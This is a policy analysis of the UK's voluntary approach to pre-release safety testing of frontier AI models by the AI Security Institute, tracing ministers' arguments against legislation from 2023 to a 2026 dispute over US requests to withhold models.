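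On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared Washington alone would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

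Anthropic also sold Fable 5.1, a public version of the same underlying model. It blocks the sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it could not get Mythos 5.1, from which AISI would have learned the most about the dangers.

An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said it was made "because they're American companies". The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico story, and AISI was reportedly not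 going to get these either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic appears to have complied. It is less clear whether OpenAI did, since it declined to comment.

Readers could have anticipated the American official's reason from the Bletchley statement's clause on models "developed within their countries". Donelan had presented access as something the companies had agreed to give, but by September 2026 a company's agreement was no longer enough, because a foreign government could ask it to wait.

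The White House reversed its request in October. American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story citing the Telegraph. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was 40 days counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. They credited AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but concluded that the institute could no longer take privileged access for granted.

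Access had therefore widened between 2024 and the spring of 2026, at least at three companies, but had become less certain by the autumn. The October decision allowed developers to share their models but did not require it. Neither the Reuters story nor Cavanaugh and Camilleri name a model that AISI has received since.

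## Donelan's claim that a law could wait

Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023 that "It is obvious that every nation will eventually have to legislate" on AI, though there would be no bill in that session of Parliament. On 17 April 2024 the Labour MP Nia Griffith asked her for an exact timeframe. According to Hansard, Donelan answered "We will legislate" and said she wanted to get the law right, but she gave no date. She repeated this position at the Seoul summit in May, as Landi (2024) reported in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*.

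Her claim was therefore about timing. It is easier to defend than the view that AI needs no law at all, but harder to test because she set no date for a law. She did give reasons for waiting, however, and each can be checked.

### The reasons for waiting

Donelan's most concrete reason was that a law would take too long. She told the committee that passing one in Britain takes about a year on average, and that the next models would be out within six months. "We did not really have a year", she said. Her arithmetic holds up, since a bill introduced on the day of that hearing would have become law around December 2024, too late for Llama 3, GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only voluntary testing could have been ready for those models.

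But this is a reason to have a voluntary arrangement while Parliament debates the bill, not a reason to put the bill off. If laws are slow to make, it is normally better to start early. A law finished in December 2024 would have arrived before Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 and gave to AISI only afterwards, and well before GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Ministers would still have had to bring the duty into force quickly, and many Acts need regulations and guidance first.

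The parliamentary calendar was also an obstacle. That Parliament had first met on 17 December 2019 and could sit for at most five years, and a bill that has not passed when Parliament dissolves is lost. A bill introduced in mid-December 2023 that took a year to pass would have had a few days to spare at best. Sunak then called an election for July 2024, so the bill would have been lost about halfway through unless the parties had agreed to hurry it. The calendar is a better argument against starting that winter than the six-month deadline. Still, Labour was promising its own rules, and a new government could have taken up a half-finished bill.

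Donelan's second reason for waiting to legislate, she told the committee, was that "no country has a full handle on exactly what the risks are". Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, agreed. He said people had been running around saying "Legislate, legislate" without saying what the law should contain.

This is a serious difficulty for a general AI law, because Parliament cannot sensibly limit dangerous abilities that nobody has identified. But a duty to let AISI examine models before release would not require MPs to know what the tests would find, since finding out is the purpose of testing. Ignorance is, if anything, an argument for such a duty. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to a public consultation, Donelan's department, DSIT, described the government's "first challenge" as "one of knowledge"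 and gave AISI the job of filling the gap, which it could not do without access to the models.

To impose even a narrow duty, ministers would have had to settle the points the Bletchley statement had left open and set a penalty for refusing to comply. Most of these are administrative choices, and other governments had already made some similar ones. By April 2024, as TIME noted, both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order required developers of powerful models to disclose the results of safety tests.

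Donelan also warned that an early law would soon be obsolete. She told the Commons in April that the government would not produce "out-of-date legislation as a gimmick", and said in Seoul that a law "can't be out of date by the time you actually publish it". The pace of change partly supported her argument. She had reminded the Commons committee that language models could barely manage a coherent sentence four years earlier and could now pass the Bar exam.

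A law that prescribed particular safeguards for the chatbots of 2023 would indeed have aged badly, but a duty to show testers a model before releasing it would age more slowly, because it applies however the model works. The definition of which models it covers is the part most likely to date. For that, DSIT officials proposed "dynamic thresholds" based on the computing power used to train a model and its results on tests of risky abilities. They thought the two together could predict capability "reasonably well", at least for now.

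Donelan also cited innovation as a reason to wait. She told the committee that some member states had "deep concerns" about the EU AI Act. In February she told peers that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands", according to Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws*. In a letter of 16 May to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Donelan (2024) repeated that before legislating the government would have to consider whether new measures would "unduly dampen innovation and competition".

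The EU Act covers many businesses that use AI, so complaints about it are weak evidence about a duty on only a handful of very large developers. Donelan also said those developers had already agreed to give access. If they were giving it, a legal duty would have added little to their costs; otherwise, the voluntary approach was not working as she described.

She could have replied that a company compelled to give access may hand over the minimum, through its lawyers. The access OpenAI gave in 2025 probably went further than any Act would have specified. This is a fair point about the quality of access, but it is weaker when a company gives none.

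All this depended on Donelan's last reason, that voluntary measures were already producing results. At the December hearing she contrasted the "tangible action" of the Bletchley agreement with the slowness of legislation. In April Chris Elmore, a Labour MP, accused the government of moving too slowly on safeguards for the most advanced models. Donelan called this "absolute tosh" and cited AISI's testing before and after deployment. Waiting for a law does little harm if companies are opening their models to testing in the meantime. If Politico was right that only Google DeepMind had done so, waiting meant that Britain was going without most of the early testing it had been promised.

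### Greg Clark's one-clause bill

Greg Clark pressed Donelan hardest on a much smaller law. In its White Paper of March 2023, the government had said it expected to require existing regulators, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, to have "due regard" to five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. The King's Speech that November, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include this requirement. In December, Clark asked Donelan how "a one-clause Bill" to create it would stifle innovation.

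His bill concerned what regulators must consider. It would not have obliged any company to show AISI a model, so citing the exchange as a proposal for compulsory testing is a mistake.

Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway and that the White Paper was meant to bring consistency. When Clark repeated the question, she said it would be "very peculiar" for a government to pass a one-clause bill on just that aspect of AI. Computer Weekly's *No UK AI legislation until timing is right, says Donelan* noted that she had not directly answered him.

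Clark pointed out the implication that she had in mind a bigger bill than the one envisaged in the White Paper. Her insistence that a bill should cover more strengthened her case for delay, because most of her objections apply more strongly to a broad law than to a short one. A broad law requires more knowledge, takes longer to write, affects more businesses and contains more that can go out of date.

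Clark himself did not demand an immediate law on access. When his committee published its final report in May 2024, he said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

### What Donelan's department conceded in February 2024

Donelan's own department had by then made much of the case against relying on companies' promises. In her foreword to the February 2024 response, she wrote that the document made a case for "targeted, binding requirements" that would one day apply to the companies building the most powerful general-purpose models.

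DSIT gave several reasons. A flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm across the economy, but no single regulator was responsible for such models, and many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the firms that built them. Officials acknowledged that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. They expected voluntary arrangements to become much harder to run if more firms reached the frontier. They also saw "an emerging consensus on the need to explore" testing the most powerful systems before deployment, including those that developers planned to release openly.

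The officials' central concession was that countries would want binding measures if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially and voluntary measures were "deemed incommensurate to the risk". They added that they thought this "could be the case". Computer Weekly reported them as judging that voluntary measures would likely fall short, which is stronger than what the officials wrote.

They also listed what would have to be true before the government legislated. Set against what was known by the end of May 2024, the list looks like this:

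| Condition for a law | Position in spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Existing measures are no longer adequate | Disputed, and hard to judge without knowing who had given access |
| Officials have found targeted measures that would reduce the risk | Partly met: DSIT had outlined thresholds and possible duties |
| The government is not confident that "all relevant parties" will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Probably met, if Politico was right about Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
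| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Largely conceded by DSIT for the most capable models |
| A law would cut risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition | Not established either way |

The condition about "all relevant parties" is the awkward one for Donelan. Her officials had asked whether every company that mattered would cooperate, but in April she told Clark only that at least one company was cooperating. Because she kept the companies' names confidential, nobody outside government could tell whether her department's own condition for a law had been met.

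Donelan could still have argued that the other conditions had not been met, and the officials warned that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks or quickly become outdated. They expected to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, but her party lost office before then.

The Lords committee to which Donelan wrote in May had called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, even though it dismissed apocalyptic warnings about AI as exaggerated, the Society for Computers and Law reported.

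### Labour's promise in office

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour opponent, had said repeatedly that his party would pass laws making technology companies share the results of their safety tests with the government, according to TIME. This was firmer than Donelan's position, but a company can share its own results without letting AISI run any tests, so Kyle's law would have left the government relying partly on the companies' own testing.

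Labour won the election of July 2024. In a written parliamentary answer on 17 October, the junior minister Feryal Clark cited the party's manifesto and wrote that the government planned "targeted requirements" for the few companies that build the most capable models. She wrote that the government would consult "shortly" on its proposals, which would put AISI on a statutory footing.

A body has a statutory footing when an Act of Parliament establishes it. This protects the body from a minister who wants to close it, but does not by itself give it power over anyone. Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* that Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told members of Parliament on 21 November that developers' agreement to submit models for testing could remain voluntary. Labour could therefore have kept its promise about AISI's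 status while leaving access to models voluntary, as it was under Donelan.

In its January 2025 reply to the Commons committee, the government agreed that Britain needed a law specific to AI and repeated its promise to consult "shortly" on binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. But the purpose of giving AISI a statutory footing was now to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

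On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether the government would make testing before deployment mandatory. According to the UK Parliament record, Feryal Clark replied on 8 July that the government would "bring forward AI legislation" and deliver on the manifesto, but she did not say whether the bill would include the testing. On 20 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan talked about progress on the government's plan for AI and growth and did not mention a bill.

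### The argument changes in 2026

By that autumn Narayan had joined the cabinet under a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and was no longer promising a general AI bill. He told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which also lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner, which is different from a ban. In any case, a rule about building models in Britain would not help AISI test models built in California.

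In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published the same day, came closest to a legislative plan. In it, the government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to deal with AI risks to essential services, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Such reporting is useful, but it does not test a model before release.

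MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, were less patient. Their November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access and of any power to halt a deployment.

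Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a legal duty of pre-release testing on 6 December. He did so because he feared that a legal step might leave Britain having "lost access to the frontier models", not because the law would come too soon, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also said that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Only days before Reynolds rejected the duty, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

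Reynolds's argument goes further than Donelan's. Donelan expected the case for a law to grow stronger as knowledge improved, but a country that fears losing access to the models has the same reason every year not to legislate. The danger is real. When the White House asked American developers in September to hold models back from AISI, a British testing duty would have put those companies under conflicting demands from two governments. But the episode is also evidence that Britain can lose access without passing a law. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Nobody has tried this, and it would work only if developers value British customers enough to accept the terms.

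Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Donelan had told MPs in December 2023 that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years. These powers arrived after two years and eight months, so her forecast was good, and in the meantime AISI had tested models that the Commission had no power to demand. But Britain still had no legal powers over developers when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI on 1 September, while the Commission did. The EU has a much larger market to bargain with than Britain, and its power to evaluate models does not entitle it to see each one before launch. But that power does give a regulator some recourse when a company declines to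 cooperate.

Labour's failure to legislate is some evidence in Donelan's favour, because a government that had promised binding rules and had no stake in defending her record also found them hard to deliver. It does not show that waiting was the right policy, since governments of both parties had the same motives to avoid offending companies whose models and investment they wanted. Her argument that a bill would take a year no longer justifies waiting, because three years have passed since her hearing.

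Delay may also have made a law harder to pass. In the spring of 2024, the companies had recently promised publicly to give access. The US government was also requiring them to disclose safety results, so a British duty to allow testing would have been consistent with American policy. By the time Reynolds spoke, Britain had to consider whether the US government would let the companies comply.
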